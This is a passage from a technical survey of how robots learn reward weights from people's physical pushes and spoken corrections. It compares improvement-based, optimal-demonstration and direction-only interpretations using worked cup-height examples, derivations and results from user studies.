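The proof for coactive learning shows that the rule works over many corrections, but not why one push should change the weights in this particular way. Losey and colleagues derive the same rule from a model of the person who pushes. Her weights are a hidden part of the situation, and each push is an observation that depends on them. In principle, the robot's best response is the solution of a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of acting with incomplete information. Solving one exactly is far too slow for an arm that has to react during a push, so they simplify it in three ways:

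- The robot plans as though it will know the true weights a moment later. It therefore never moves just to find out how the person will react, and it never relies on her to move the arm.
- It keeps one best estimate of the weights instead of a probability for every possible set.
- It turns the force of the push into a corrected trajectory by bending the planned path, and then asks which weights would explain that trajectory.

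For the last step, the robot needs the probability of the corrected trajectory under each set of weights:

P(ξ_C | ξ_R, θ) = exp[R(ξ_C) − λ‖ξ_C − ξ_R‖²] / [sum of exp[R(ξ) − λ‖ξ − ξ_R‖²] over all trajectories ξ]

This is the noisy-rational model plus a term with λ (lambda) that penalizes the distance between the corrected and the current trajectory, because a larger change takes more effort. If λ is zero, the formula reduces to the demonstration model.

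The penalty explains why a sensible person might stop short of what she wants. With a λ of 1.5, someone who wants the cup at 0.3 m is most likely to stop at 0.6 m, because the benefit of going lower no longer justifies the effort. A robot that knew λ could work backward from 0.6 m to 0.3 m. But if λ were 0.5, the same push would suggest that she wanted the cup at 0.5 m, and the robot can't tell from a single push which λ is right.

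The derivation by Losey and colleagues does not use the penalty in this way. The sum in the denominator covers every possible trajectory, which is too many to compute, so they estimate it with Laplace's approximation. This method replaces a complicated function with a bell curve around one point, and the total under a bell curve is easy to calculate. They choose the robot's current trajectory as that point. The distance penalty is zero there, so the denominator becomes roughly proportional to exp[R(ξ_R)], and the probability becomes

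P(ξ_C | ξ_R, θ) ≈ exp[R(ξ_C) − R(ξ_R) − λ‖ξ_C − ξ_R‖²]

After this step, the corrected trajectory is compared only with the current one, as the improvement interpretation requires, rather than with every trajectory the person could have produced. The penalty is now the same for all weights, so it no longer affects what the robot learns.

For the cup, the difference in reward between the pushed path and the current path is 0.4·(0.7 − w). This difference is positive when the wanted height w is below 0.7 m, and it grows as w falls. Taken alone, the approximate formula therefore favors ever lower heights, including impossible ones below the tabletop. In this example, the approximation is close to the exact formula only if the person wants a height near 0.8 m or if λ is large.

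The robot's initial beliefs keep the estimate within reason. Losey and colleagues assume that the true weights probably lie near the initial weights θ₀, with a bell curve whose variance is η. The most probable weights are then the ones that maximize

θ·[Φ(ξ_C) − Φ(ξ_R)] − ‖θ − θ₀‖²/(2η)

The first term favors weights that separate the two trajectories as far as possible, and the second keeps the weights from moving too far. Setting the derivative to zero gives

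θ = θ₀ + η·[Φ(ξ_C) − Φ(ξ_R)]

This is the preference perceptron. Each further push adds another term of the same kind.

The step size now expresses how wrong the initial weights might be, and it also determines how high the robot carries the cup. After the push from 0.8 to 0.6 m, a robot with a step size of 1 plans to carry the cup at 0.7 m. With a step size of 2 it plans 0.6 m, and with 5 it plans 0.3 m. With a step size of 0.5 it plans 0.75 m and still ranks 0.8 m above 0.6 m, which contradicts the comparison that the push expressed. The push implies only that the wanted height is below 0.7 m. The particular height the robot chooses depends on the step size its designers picked.

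### Where maximum margin planning differs

Maximum margin planning, which Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich introduced in 2006, can use the same update even though it treats the corrected trajectory as a demonstration. The demonstration has to score higher than every other trajectory by a margin, so the learner only has to compare it with the highest-scoring one. If the demonstration doesn't exceed that score by the margin, the learner shifts the weights toward the demonstration's features and away from those of the highest-scoring trajectory.

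The robot plans by maximizing its estimated reward, so its current trajectory is the highest-scoring one. Replacing the demonstration with the corrected trajectory and dropping the margin therefore makes the first step the same as in the preference perceptron.

The two methods give different results when the robot uses the correction again. Suppose the first update, with a step size of 5, lowers the cup to 0.3 m. Maximum margin planning still treats the path at 0.6 m as the best one. Because 0.3 m now scores higher, it raises the weight on height until the cup returns to 0.6 m. If the correction is treated as an improvement, the weights need no change, because weights that favor 0.3 m still rank 0.6 m above 0.8 m. The robot leaves the cup at 0.3 m unless the person pushes it again.

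Jain and colleagues compared the preference perceptron, which treats a correction as an improvement, with a version of maximum margin planning that treats it as the best trajectory for its task. They retrained the latter after every round on all the corrections so far. Experts rated 1,300 grocery and 2,100 household trajectories from 1 to 5, and the researchers checked whether each method ranked the highly rated ones first. The preference perceptron did much better in both settings, even though the researchers had tuned one of maximum margin planning's parameters with hindsight. They explain that maximum margin planning accumulated contradictory examples, because a trajectory treated as the best in one round could be replaced by another in the next.

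This comparison is better evidence than the proof for treating corrections as improvements, because it tests both assumptions on the same tasks. But one method adjusts its weights a little after each correction, while the other retrains from scratch on the whole collection, and this difference may account for part of the gap.

### Learning from pushes on a real arm

Bajcsy and colleagues tested the derived rule with ten people and a seven-joint arm. All ten had technical backgrounds, but none had used this robot. The arm carried a cup and made a different mistake in each of three tasks: it tilted the cup, held it too high above the table or moved it over a laptop. Participants saw the robot's original motion and the correct one, and had to get the robot to perform the correct one with as little contact as possible. They did each task twice with the arm learning from their pushes and twice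 with it using ordinary impedance control.

With the learning robot, participants used less force and touched the arm for less time, and the robot's motion was closer to the correct one. All three differences were statistically significant. On a scale from 1 to 7, ratings rose from 1.7 to 5.1 for how well the robot understood what people wanted, from 1.8 to 4.8 for collaboration, and from 1.25 to 5.1 for how little effort the robot required.

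Participants did not find the learning robot more predictable. They rated it 4.7 for how easy its responses were to anticipate, against 4.9 for impedance control. Neither this difference nor the one on a second question, about surprise, was significant. A robot that replans its whole motion after a push can be harder to follow than one that springs back, and one participant said that the learning robot would sometimes "fall into another mode" after a hard enough push. People also did slightly better on a second attempt with impedance control but not with the learning robot, which may mean that impedance control is easier to get used to.

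The study is good evidence that a robot should learn something from a push. It is much weaker evidence that the robot should treat the push as an improvement rather than an optimal demonstration, because the comparison robot learned nothing. The experimenters also chose the correct motion themselves, and the robot had only one weight to learn in each task.

A simulation by Losey and colleagues compares learning with a stronger alternative, in which the robot adopts the bent path as its new plan without updating its weights. The robot carried coffee across a plane, and a simulated person guided it away from a laptop whenever it strayed too far from the path she wanted. When the robot only bent its path, each correction changed the motion locally, so the person had to keep correcting it. When it used the bent path to update its weights, it replanned the rest of the motion and avoided the laptop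 by itself after four corrections. Learning required fewer corrections and less effort from the person.

The simulated person in this test guided the robot all the way back to the path she wanted. The benefit therefore came from learning weights that apply to the whole motion. The test doesn't show how well the rule works for corrections that stop halfway.

Losey and colleagues also checked how much worse the robot performs when it keeps only one estimate of the weights. In a problem small enough to allow a fuller calculation, a robot that tracked a probability for each candidate set of weights had a normalized regret of 0.55, compared with 0.62 for one that kept a single estimate. Both had much less regret than impedance control.

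### Ranking a correction above its neighbors

All these methods need someone to choose the features in advance. Shaunak Mehta and Dylan Losey remove this requirement in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*. Their robot learns the reward with neural networks by comparing pairs of trajectories. Each comparison applies the noisy-rational model to just two options, and training adjusts the networks so that the trajectory that should be preferred gets a probability close to 1.

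A correction produces two kinds of comparison. The corrected part of the motion should score higher than the part it replaced, because the correction is an improvement. It should also score higher than random variations of itself, on the assumption that the person has shown the right way to do that part. This second comparison treats the corrected part as a demonstration, so it again risks ranking 0.6 m above 0.55 m.

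The extra comparisons are especially useful when the reward model is a neural network. If the reward is a weighted sum of a few features, a single comparison already limits which rewards are possible. A network can represent almost any reward, so it can satisfy one comparison in countless ways and needs more examples to learn a useful one.

In simulations with six inputs from a person, Mehta and Losey found that their method had less regret when it learned from corrections alone than from demonstrations alone. They attribute this to the person giving all the demonstrations before the robot learned anything, whereas each correction responded to what the robot had learned so far. The simulated people knew the true reward and tried to maximize it, which is a more favorable case than a person who stops early.

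They also compared the networks with coactive learning on a real arm, again with simulated people. When the robot had all the relevant features, coactive learning did as well or better, because it had less to learn. When a feature was missing, coactive learning fit every correction using only the features it had. The networks then had lower regret on two of the three tasks, keeping the arm away from a laptop and keeping a cup upright. On the third, moving close to the table, the difference was not statistically significant.

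In a study with 15 people, the robot learned one of three tasks from two demonstrations, two corrections and two rankings of its own trajectories. It generally came closer to the intended motion than robots that learned with other methods from the same number of inputs. Because the robot received all three kinds of feedback, the study cannot show how much the corrections contributed.

Mehta and Losey acknowledge that their method assumes people's inputs are right on average. In their example of how this can fail, a person who can't reach the far side of a table may move the robot only part of the way toward it every time. The errors all go in the same direction, so collecting more inputs doesn't cancel them out. Mehta and Losey suggest combining such inputs with rankings, since someone who can't push the arm to the far side can still see which of two motions ends closer to it.

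## The case for learning only the direction of a correction

A person can also push too far. Suppose the robot now carries the cup at 0.4 m, the person still wants 0.3 m, and her next push takes the cup down to 0.1 m. The push makes things worse, raising the squared error from 0.01 to 0.04. A robot that treats the push as an improvement infers that she prefers 0.1 m to 0.4 m, and so that she wants a height below their midpoint, 0.25 m, which wrongly rules out 0.3 m. A robot that learns only the direction of the push correctly infers that the cup should be lower than 0.4 m.

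Jin and colleagues argue that this mistake becomes easier to make as the robot improves. From 0.8 m, every push downward is an improvement, even one that ends at the tabletop. From 0.4 m, a push helps only if it ends between 0.2 and 0.4 m, and from 0.32 m the range is only 4 cm wide. For any task, the pushes that help lie inside a contour of equal cost around the wanted motion, and this contour shrinks as the robot approaches that motion. But pushes in a helpful direction make up half of all possible pushes, however close the robot is.

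The regret bound for coactive learning counts overshooting as slack, but overshooting can still make the robot's next motion worse. With a step size of 2, the preference perceptron would copy this mistake in full and plan to carry the cup at 0.1 m.

### From a push to a cut

Jin and colleagues assume that each correction a satisfies

⟨−∇J(u, θ*), a⟩ > 0

Here J is the cost under the person's true weights θ*, and u is the sequence of motor commands that produces the current trajectory. The gradient ∇J points in the direction that raises the cost fastest, so −∇J points in the direction that lowers it fastest. The angle brackets denote the inner product, which multiplies the matching components of two lists and adds the results. The inner product is positive when the two directions are less than 90° apart. The push therefore doesn't have to point straight toward the best motion, and a push twice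 as large also satisfies the condition.

If the cost is bowl-shaped, as it is for the cup, every push that improves the motion also satisfies this condition, so the assumption is strictly weaker than requiring every push to improve the motion. It can fail with more complicated costs. For example, the best route may lie on the far side of an obstacle, and a push toward that route may at first bring the arm closer to the obstacle. The method can still handle such costs if all the corrections lead toward the same locally best motion.

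The robot uses its equations of motion to calculate how a push at one moment affects the rest of the trajectory, so it doesn't have to guess the person's intended path by deforming its own, as Losey and colleagues' robot does. But the correction has to be a change in the robot's commands, such as a steering angle or a joint torque. When someone pushes a robot's hand, software first has to convert the force into torques at the joints.

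Because the cost is a weighted sum of features, its gradient depends linearly on the weights. The condition on the push then becomes a condition on the weights:

n·θ* + b < 0

The robot can calculate the vector n and the number b from the push and its trajectory. Each possible set of weights θ is a point in a space with one axis per feature, and the points where n·θ + b is zero form a plane. The true weights lie on one side of this plane, so the robot can rule out any weights on the other side.

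For the cup, the weight on height, v, is twice the wanted height, so the slope of the cost at height h is 2h − v. At 0.4 m, moving down lowers the cost only if v is less than 0.8, so the wanted height must be below 0.4 m. The robot's current estimate of v is exactly 0.8, so the cut passes through that estimate. Every cut passes through the current estimate because the robot chose its trajectory to minimize the cost under its current weights, which makes the slope under those weights zero in every direction.

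### Choosing the next weights

Since each cut passes through the current estimate, the robot can influence how much a correction will remove. If its estimate is near the edge of the remaining region, an unlucky cut may remove only a sliver. Jin and colleagues therefore keep the estimate near the center:

1. The designers set a lower and an upper limit for each weight. Together these limits form a box, which should be large enough to contain the true weights.
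2. The robot finds the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the remaining region and takes its center as the current weights.
3. The robot plans a trajectory with these weights and carries it out, and the person corrects it.
4. The robot calculates the plane for this correction and discards the weights on the wrong side.
5. The robot repeats steps 2 to 4 until the region is small enough or the person is satisfied.

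With a single weight, learning only the direction of a correction is like a guessing game in which the only answers are "higher" and "lower". Suppose the robot considers heights from 0 to 1.6 m and starts in the middle, at 0.8 m. The first push down leaves 0 to 0.8 m, so the robot tries 0.4 m. The person pushes down again and overshoots to 0.1 m. The robot uses only the direction of the push, which leaves 0 to 0.4 m, so it tries 0.2 m. This is too low, so the person pushes up. The remaining range is 0.2 to 0.4 m, and its middle, 0.3 m, happens to be the height she wants.

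With several weights, the convergence result states that each cut removes at least 1/r of the remaining volume, where r is the number of weights. After k corrections, at most (1 − 1/r)ᵏ of the original volume is left. If no limit of the box is further than R from zero, the region shrinks to the volume of a cube with sides of length 2ε after at most

r·ln(R/ε) / [−ln(1 − 1/r)]

corrections. For four weights between 0 and 5 and an ε of 0.1, this comes to 55. The number grows roughly with the square of the number of weights, so long lists of features are expensive.

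A small volume does not guarantee that every weight is accurate, because a region can be very thin but long. If no correction depends on a feature, the robot may remain unsure of that feature's weight.

### Accurate weights and low regret

The bound for coactive learning concerns regret, while this one concerns the weights. A robot with the wrong weights may still have no regret, because different weights often produce the same trajectory. The person watching it would then have nothing to correct. The error could matter later, since two sets of weights that lead to the same path around one table may lead to different paths in another room.

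Jin and colleagues showed the difference in a simulation of a pendulum that has to swing upright. They compared their method with the preference perceptron, using simulated corrections of three fixed sizes. With the two larger sizes, the perceptron settled on incorrect weights even though its regret and trajectory error had fallen to zero. With the largest size, both rose sharply again after about 30 corrections, probably because the corrections had begun to overshoot. The smallest size avoided this but made learning slow. Their directional method found the true weights in all three cases and needed fewer corrections.

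The simulation favored the directional method because every correction pointed in a direction that lowered the true cost, and its size stayed the same however close the pendulum was to the desired motion. A real person would probably push more gently as the pendulum got close. The result shows that overshooting can disrupt learning, but finding out how often it does would require corrections from real people.

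### Two games and a quadrotor

Jin and colleagues then tested both methods with 17 volunteers from Purdue University's engineering college, five of whom had no background in robotics or a related field. In one game, the volunteers taught a simulated two-joint arm to reach a target without hitting an obstacle. In the other, they taught a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, to fly through a gate. The robots had no information about the obstacle or the gate. The volunteers corrected them with a keyboard and played five rounds of each game with each method, without knowing which method was in use. A round failed if the robot had not succeeded after 20 corrections in the arm game or 15 in the quadrotor game.

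| Game | What the robot used | Success rate | Corrections per successful round | Failed rounds before steady success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm | Direction only | 98% | 3.7 | 0 |
| Arm | Direction and size | 80% | 11.2 | 0.8 |
| Quadrotor | Direction only | 94% | 3.3 | 0 |
| Quadrotor | Direction and size | 82% | 12.2 | 0.2 |

All the differences were statistically significant except for early failures in the quadrotor game. In a survey afterward, 10 of the 17 said that the robot using the directional method seemed much smarter.

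Two features of the study make it hard to attribute the whole gap to ignoring size. First, participants set the size of a correction by how long they held down a key, which is probably harder to judge than a push on a real arm. Second, the directional method jumps to the middle of the remaining region, while the perceptron takes a step of fixed scale from its current weights. An improvement also gives a linear condition on the weights, so a robot could use improvements as cuts in the same algorithm. The study did not test this combination, so part of the reduction in corrections may come from the cutting rather than from ignoring size.

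In a test with a real quadrotor, one person who was new to the work gave the corrections, after practicing on the simulated version. On its first flight, the quadrotor missed the gate on the right, and the person corrected it sideways. On the second it flew too low, and the person pressed "up". On the third it came too close to the left pillar and triggered an emergency stop, but the person had already sent a correction, which still counted. The fourth flight went through the gate and reached the target.

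### Learning a safety limit

*Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extends the cutting method to safety constraints. Unlike costs, which can be traded against each other, these constraints should hold whatever else the robot would gain by breaking them. In model predictive control (MPC), a robot plans a short stretch of motion, carries out the first step and plans again. The task's cost is known, but the weights that define the safety limit are not. A trajectory ξ is safe if g(ξ) ≤ 0, where g is a sum of features with these unknown weights, plus a term with a fixed weight.

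To turn this limit into something with a slope, the robot adds a penalty to the cost J of its task:

B(ξ) = J(ξ) − γ·ln(−g(ξ))

The penalty rises without bound as the trajectory approaches the limit, and γ sets how strongly the robot keeps its distance. Each correction now gives two cuts. The first comes from assuming that the push points in a direction that lowers B under the person's true limit. The second comes from assuming that the robot's plan was still safe when the person stepped in, because people usually correct a vehicle before it crashes.

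If the box contains a small ball of weights that match what the person considers safe, the robot finds acceptable weights within a calculable number of corrections. If the box contains none, every cut still keeps the side where the acceptable weights lie, so the remaining region shrinks toward the boundary of the box. If the robot's estimate is very close to the boundary after the maximum number of corrections, the robot reports that no weights in the box fit. In a simulated pendulum test with the true weights outside the box, the algorithm stopped after seven corrections with its estimate near the boundary.

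This test detects limits that are too narrow, but it may not detect a missing feature. If a feature is missing, there may be no suitable weights anywhere, and contradictory corrections could shrink the region around a point in the middle of the box, where the test would not detect the problem.

Xie and colleagues recruited 15 people for two simulated games, in which a drone had to pass through a gate and a robot arm through a narrow slot. People succeeded in 89% of trials in both games, with an average of about 16 corrections per success. The same people then taught a real arm to pour water into a sink while moving past it, correcting the arm by pushing it. They succeeded 84% of the time, with about seven corrections. These studies did not compare the method with any other, so they show that it is usable but not that it is better than also learning from the size of each correction.

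The limit learned in the drone game matched only the top edge of the gate. All the targets were above the gate, so the drone kept rising toward the top edge and most corrections happened there. With a target below the gate, the same drone would fail. Xie and colleagues suggest training with more varied targets.

### What ignoring size costs

When a push is an improvement, its size is useful. The first push, from 0.8 to 0.6 m, implies a wanted height below 0.7 m if the robot treats it as an improvement, but only below 0.8 m if the robot uses the direction alone. Small pushes show more clearly what is lost by ignoring size. Suppose the cup is at 0.32 m, the robot still considers any height from 0 to 0.64 m possible, and the person nudges the cup down by 2 cm. A robot that uses only the direction tries 0.16 m, just as it would after a hard shove.

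A more serious problem is that the robot never undoes a cut. Suppose it has narrowed the range to 0 to 0.8 m and is carrying the cup at 0.4 m when the person bumps it upward by mistake. The robot discards every height below 0.4 m, including the one she wants. If she then keeps pushing down, it will try 0.6 m, 0.5 m, 0.45 m and so on, approaching 0.4 m but never going below it. The preference perceptron would recover, because later pushes can move its weights back. Wrong cuts were the main cause of failure in Xie and colleagues' user studies. In one drone trial, a participant mistakenly pressed "up" at the start and could not correct the drone's motion afterward.

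Jin and colleagues reply that people's corrections only have to point the right way on average. The robot can average several corrections to the same plan, given during one run or over several repetitions, and make a single cut. If a person pushes down twice and up once with equal force, the average still points down.

Averaging corrections helps with occasional slips, but it takes several corrections to make one update, and in the meantime the robot has to keep repeating or finishing a plan that it already has reason to change. Averaging also makes the size of each correction matter again, because one hard push in the wrong direction can outweigh two gentle ones in the right direction. Keyboard corrections avoid this problem because every press has the same size. The robot would have to scale pushes on its arm to equal length before averaging them.

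### Methods that tolerate wrong cuts

A later paper, *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), replaces the single irreversible cut with voting over batches of answers. If the designers expect at most two wrong answers in a batch of ten, the robot keeps every reward function that agrees with at least eight. The true reward function is then kept as long as the batch contains no more than two errors. The robot does not have to work out which answers were wrong, but it rules out fewer reward functions with each batch and so may need more batches.

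In this work, simulated people gave feedback by choosing between two trajectories. When 30% of the choices were wrong, the method scored 417 on a simulated walking task, compared with 277 for a standard method of learning from preferences. A robot that knew the true reward scored 473. With no wrong choices, the method scored 459 and the standard one 444. In these tests, the designers assumed the correct error rate. In another test with 20% errors, assuming 30% did little harm, but assuming none made performance much worse. The same voting could apply to cuts from pushes, although people who misjudge a motion may repeat the error throughout a batch.

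*Interpreting and Improving Optimal Control Problems with Directional Corrections* (Barron and Zhang, 2025) uses penalties instead of cuts. It also accepts corrections to a robot's position or speed, such as "slower" or "further left", which are often easier for people to give than changes to its commands. For each part of the cost, the robot calculates the direction in which that part alone would move the plan, then takes the inner product of that direction with the correction. A negative result means that this part would move the plan against the correction. The robot then chooses the weights that minimize the total disagreement. No single correction can rule out a set of weights, so the others can outweigh a mistaken one.

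They allow disagreement because the robot's dynamics may make some corrections impossible to satisfy. The calculation can also locate the cause of a problem. In one simulation, a robot slowed down long before it reached a wrongly detected obstacle. The obstacle added nothing to the cost at the moment of the correction, but the method still identified it as the main reason for the low speed. Barron and Zhang report only numerical examples, and in the tests that adjusted weights, a program generated the corrections from fixed requirements. The results therefore don't show how well the penalties handle human mistakes.

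Singh, Caniot and colleagues (2026), in *When, Where, and What to Correct*, trust people's corrections even less. A person makes small adjustments to a humanoid robot's arm movements during eight to ten runs of a task. The robot finds the few combinations of joint movements that account for nearly all of these adjustments (two or three for an arm with seven joints). It then tries moving both ways along these combinations and uses the success of each attempt to learn which direction to move and how far. The corrections therefore determine which kinds of movement the robot tries, but it can still find the right direction if the person pushes the wrong way.

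This raised the average success rate for stacking trays, inserting a marker into a groove and stacking cups from 33% to 75%, with 12 trials per task. A robot that learned to copy the corrections succeeded in 31% of trials, and it stacked the trays only three times, compared with seven for the uncorrected robot. The copying robot could use all seven joints freely, which may explain part of the difference.

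Singh and colleagues also restricted a copying model to the same combinations of movements. Along the main combination, the copying model's adjustments had the same sign as those learned from success in only 38% of the situations where the adjustments were not negligible. The copying model predicted people's corrections poorly, so this doesn't necessarily mean that people pushed the wrong way. Their method also needs a signal of whether the robot has succeeded. A camera can check whether a tray is in place, but the only such signal for the height of a cup is the person's judgment.

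## What spoken corrections tell a robot

If a person says "lower" while the robot carries a cup at 0.8 m, the robot learns that the cup should be below 0.8 m, as it would from the direction of a push. A push also ends at a height the robot can copy, but the word "lower" doesn't specify one, so the robot has to get the size of the change from another source.

Other phrases, such as "put it on the tray", specify a target, and a robot that puts the cup on the tray has done everything the speaker asked. The three ways to interpret a push therefore also apply to spoken corrections. Designers also have to decide how long a correction applies, since "slower" could refer to the next few seconds, the rest of the task or every task from now on.

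### Advice with a sign and no size

In an early method called COACH (Corrective Advice Communicated by Humans), the designers choose the size. Celemin, Maeda and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement learning of motor skills using Policy Search and human corrective advice*, describe how it works. Right after the robot acts, the person can say whether some part of the action should have been larger or smaller, using a keyboard, a gesture or her voice. The robot then corrects its policy as though its error had been

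error = h·e

Here h is the person's advice, +1 or −1, and e is a constant that the designers set beforehand.

The robot also learns to predict her advice in each situation, and it uses the prediction to decide how much to change its behavior. If she says "lower" several times in a row, the prediction becomes stronger and the robot makes larger changes. If she alternates between "lower" and "higher", the prediction approaches zero and the changes become smaller. She can therefore express "much lower" by repeating "lower", even though no single correction specifies an amount. The changes are permanent, but they mainly affect situations similar to the one she commented on.

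Celemin and colleagues combined this advice with policy search, in which a robot tries variations of a movement and shifts toward those that score best. Scoring the variations limits the effect of occasional wrong advice. With advice, the robots learned 4 to 40 times faster than with policy search alone, depending on the task. They learned to swing a ball on a string into a cup about four times faster. Advice suits such movements because they can be too fast for a person to guide the arm by hand.

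### Learning from comparative phrases

COACH needs a fixed list of things to increase or decrease. Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, let people use ordinary phrases such as "move farther from the stove". Part of this work first appeared at a conference in 2024. The robot learns beforehand what such phrases mean:

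1. The researchers collect pairs of trajectories, each with a phrase that describes how the second differs from the first. The phrase expresses no preference. "Move faster" is correct if the second trajectory is faster, even if nobody wants that.
2. A neural network turns each trajectory into a list of numbers φ (phi), which is a point in a shared space. A pretrained language model turns the phrase into an arrow ψ (psi) in the same space.
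3. Training adjusts both networks until the arrow for the phrase points from the first trajectory toward the second. It does this by minimizing −log[sigmoid(ψ·(φ_B − φ_A))], where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)).
4. A further term in the training keeps trajectories within a distance of about 1 from the origin and gives every arrow a length close to 1.

Because the arrows are all about equally long, their length can hold little information about how far the robot should go.

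The robot can use a phrase in two ways, as an invented example shows. Suppose the space has only two axes, height and speed. The current trajectory is at (0.4, 0.3), and the arrow for "lower" is (−1, 0). The robot can choose between two other trajectories, a slightly lower one at (0.3, 0.4) and a much lower one at (−0.3, 0.4).

The first use is to improve the current trajectory φ. The robot picks the trajectory φ′ with the highest value of

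ψ·(φ′ − φ) / (‖φ′‖·‖φ‖)

All three trajectories are 0.5 from the origin, so the denominator is always 0.25. The slightly lower trajectory scores 0.1/0.25 = 0.4 and the much lower one scores 0.7/0.25 = 2.8, so the robot picks the much lower one. If that is too low and the person says "higher", the original trajectory scores 2.8 and the slightly lower one scores 2.4, so the robot returns to the original trajectory.

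The second use is to learn a reward. The robot adds the arrow to its current trajectory, which gives an imaginary trajectory at (−0.6, 0.3), and assumes that the person prefers it to the current one. The noisy-rational model with two options gives the probability of this preference. The robot also learns from the corrections she did not give. She could have said "slower" or "faster", so the imaginary lower trajectory should also have a higher reward than the imaginary slower and faster ones.

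Hirota and colleagues represent the reward with a neural network, but a weighted sum makes the arithmetic easier to follow. If both weights start at zero, every comparison has a probability of 50%. A learning step of size 1 then adds half the difference between the preferred trajectory and the other one:

- The comparison with the current trajectory adds half of (−1, 0), which is (−0.5, 0).
- The differences from the slower and faster trajectories are (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Their average is (−1, 0), which adds another (−0.5, 0).

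The weight on height is now −1 and the weight on speed is still 0. The robot assigns a 73% probability to the lower trajectory being better than the current one.

Training teaches the robot only the direction of a phrase, but the robot then treats the phrase as an improvement of a fixed size. This can cause the same trouble as a push that goes too far. Suppose the person wants a height of 0 on this scale. She says "lower" at 0.4 and "higher" at −0.3, and both corrections are consistent with what she wants. But the robot infers that −0.6 is better than 0.4 and that 0.7 is better than −0.3. If her reward falls equally fast on both sides of the height she wants, the first comparison puts that height below −0.1 and the second puts it above 0.2, which can't both be true. A robot that used only the directions would correctly place it between −0.3 and 0.4.

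### Simulations and user studies with phrases

The simulations used two robot arms, one lifting a cube next to a bottle and the other pressing a button. The arrow pointed the right way about 85% of the time for the first arm and 83% for the second, on trajectories and phrases held back from training. When the robot used phrases only to improve its current trajectory, its reward rose but stayed below the best possible. Hirota and colleagues explain that each step ignores the earlier ones, so the robot can get stuck looping between good trajectories, as in the example with "lower" and "higher".

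Reward learning uses all the phrases given so far. It learned simulated people's preferences faster from phrases than from choices between two trajectories. However, each simulated person's reward was a weighted sum of features such as height and speed. With such a reward, a larger change in the right direction is always better if nothing else changes, so the simulations could not reveal the problem that arises when someone prefers a middle height.

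In the user studies, a real robot arm had to take a spoon from a hook above a stove without hitting a pan. Ten people each taught the robot twice, once with 20 phrases and once with 20 choices between two trajectories. They rated the robot's best trajectory after every five answers and filled out a survey afterward. With phrases, the ratings were significantly higher overall and the survey scores were 24% higher. Giving a phrase also took 11% less time on average than making a choice, even though people had to type the phrases, because they watched one trajectory instead of two. However, eight people were satisfied with the convenience of choices, compared with six for phrases.

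Hirota and colleagues also had the robot choose which trajectory to show next. For this, they assume that a person is more likely to use a phrase the better its arrow lines up with the difference between the trajectory shown and the one she wants. This assumption is much closer to the direction reading. Choosing trajectories this way sped up learning in simulation. In a study with another ten people, the ratings were slightly higher, but the difference was not significant, perhaps because the robot had only 32 trajectories to choose from.

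These studies are good evidence that a robot learns more from a phrase than from a choice between two trajectories, but they did not compare phrases with pushes. Each phrase also had to concern only one feature and objects that the robot knew from training, and the method cannot yet handle something like "Be careful around that stove".

### A model that stands in for the trainer

*CueLearner* (Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues, 2025) uses only the direction of spoken corrections such as "more to the left", which it calls relative feedback, and lets the robot work out the size of the change. Formally, relative feedback is the direction in which changing the action would raise its long-term value fastest, scaled to length 1, or zero if the action is already the best one. CueLearner changes the robot's actions directly, whereas the cutting-plane method for pushes rules out sets of weights.

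A neural network f learns to predict the feedback for any situation s and action a, multiplied by a small step size. The robot then applies the network to its own action again and again:

new action = old action + f(s, old action)

Suppose the best heading is 30°, the robot proposes 10° and the step size is 5°. The network has learned that people say "more to the left" at 10°, so the robot tries 15°, then 20°, 25° and 30°, where the network predicts no further change. The robot can find the full 20° correction, even though no single label contained it, because the labels are "left" on one side of the best heading and "right" on the other. The trained network replaces the trainer, so the robot can correct itself in situations nobody has commented on.

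Its errors can build up, like those of a policy trained by imitation, so Schiavi and colleagues use DAgger to collect new labels on the adjusted actions. They can also limit how far the final action is from the original.

They compared this with a robot that learned from optimal corrections, which give the exact change needed. Both had to adapt a simulated billiards player to a constant aiming error, to wrong readings of the balls' positions and to a slight tilt in gravity. The robot that learned from relative feedback needed about as many labels and performed almost as well in the end. This supports the view that a robot can learn without being told the size of each correction if it gets enough corrections. But the designers limited the adjustments to 1° in the first case and 0.3° in the others, so both robots started with a narrow range of possible sizes. Programs supplied all the labels,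 so the test didn't include human mistakes.

Relative feedback lowered the success rate when it allowed large heading adjustments. In a very different environment, a simulated four-legged robot reached its goal in 68% of attempts without the feedback, 65% with adjustments of up to 60°, and 61% with adjustments of up to 180°. Under the 180° limit, adjustments from a route planner that had the correct headings raised the rate to 93%, so large corrections would have helped if the network could have learned them.

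The method worked well for a simple preference. After about 500 labels, the robot passed obstacles on the preferred side 96% of the time and reached its goal as often as before.

Relative feedback can also guide a robot that is learning a task from scratch. For billiards, it worked about as well as the same number of demonstrations. For navigation, it took 350 to 500 relative labels to match 50 to 100 demonstrated actions, probably because simply heading for the goal is a good strategy that is easy to copy. Both methods needed far fewer labels than learning from feedback that only rated actions as good or bad. In a final test, the researchers themselves gave 500 labels in under 40 minutes, choosing between "clockwise", "counterclockwise" and "already optimal". A real robot using the resulting policy got through several obstacle courses with only minor scrapes.

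### Adding words to a push

If a person speaks while she pushes, the robot can use both. Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, assume that she compares the robot's behavior with what she wants and picks words that would move the robot's weights from their current values toward hers. An utterance is thus a noisy report of a change in the weights. One call to a language model picks out the features that the words concern. A second call estimates the change μ (mu) for each feature and how confident the robot should be in it. The robot then updates each weight as follows:

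new weight = old weight + (v·ΔΦ + μ) / (v/p + 1)

ΔΦ is the change the push caused in the feature, v is the variance of the language model's estimate, and p is the variance of the robot's prior belief about the weight. A high v means the words were vague, so the robot relies on the push. For features the words do not concern, p is very small, so those weights hardly change.

In the cup example, the weight on height starts at 1.6, and the push to 0.6 m changes the feature by −0.2. With a p of 2, the push alone gives a weight of 1.2 and a planned height of 0.6 m, as before. Suppose she also says "lower", and the language model estimates a change of −0.8 in the weight. If the robot relied entirely on that estimate, it would plan 0.4 m. With a v of 2, the new weight is 1.0 and the robot plans 0.5 m. The −0.8 is the language model's guess, because she didn't say how much lower.

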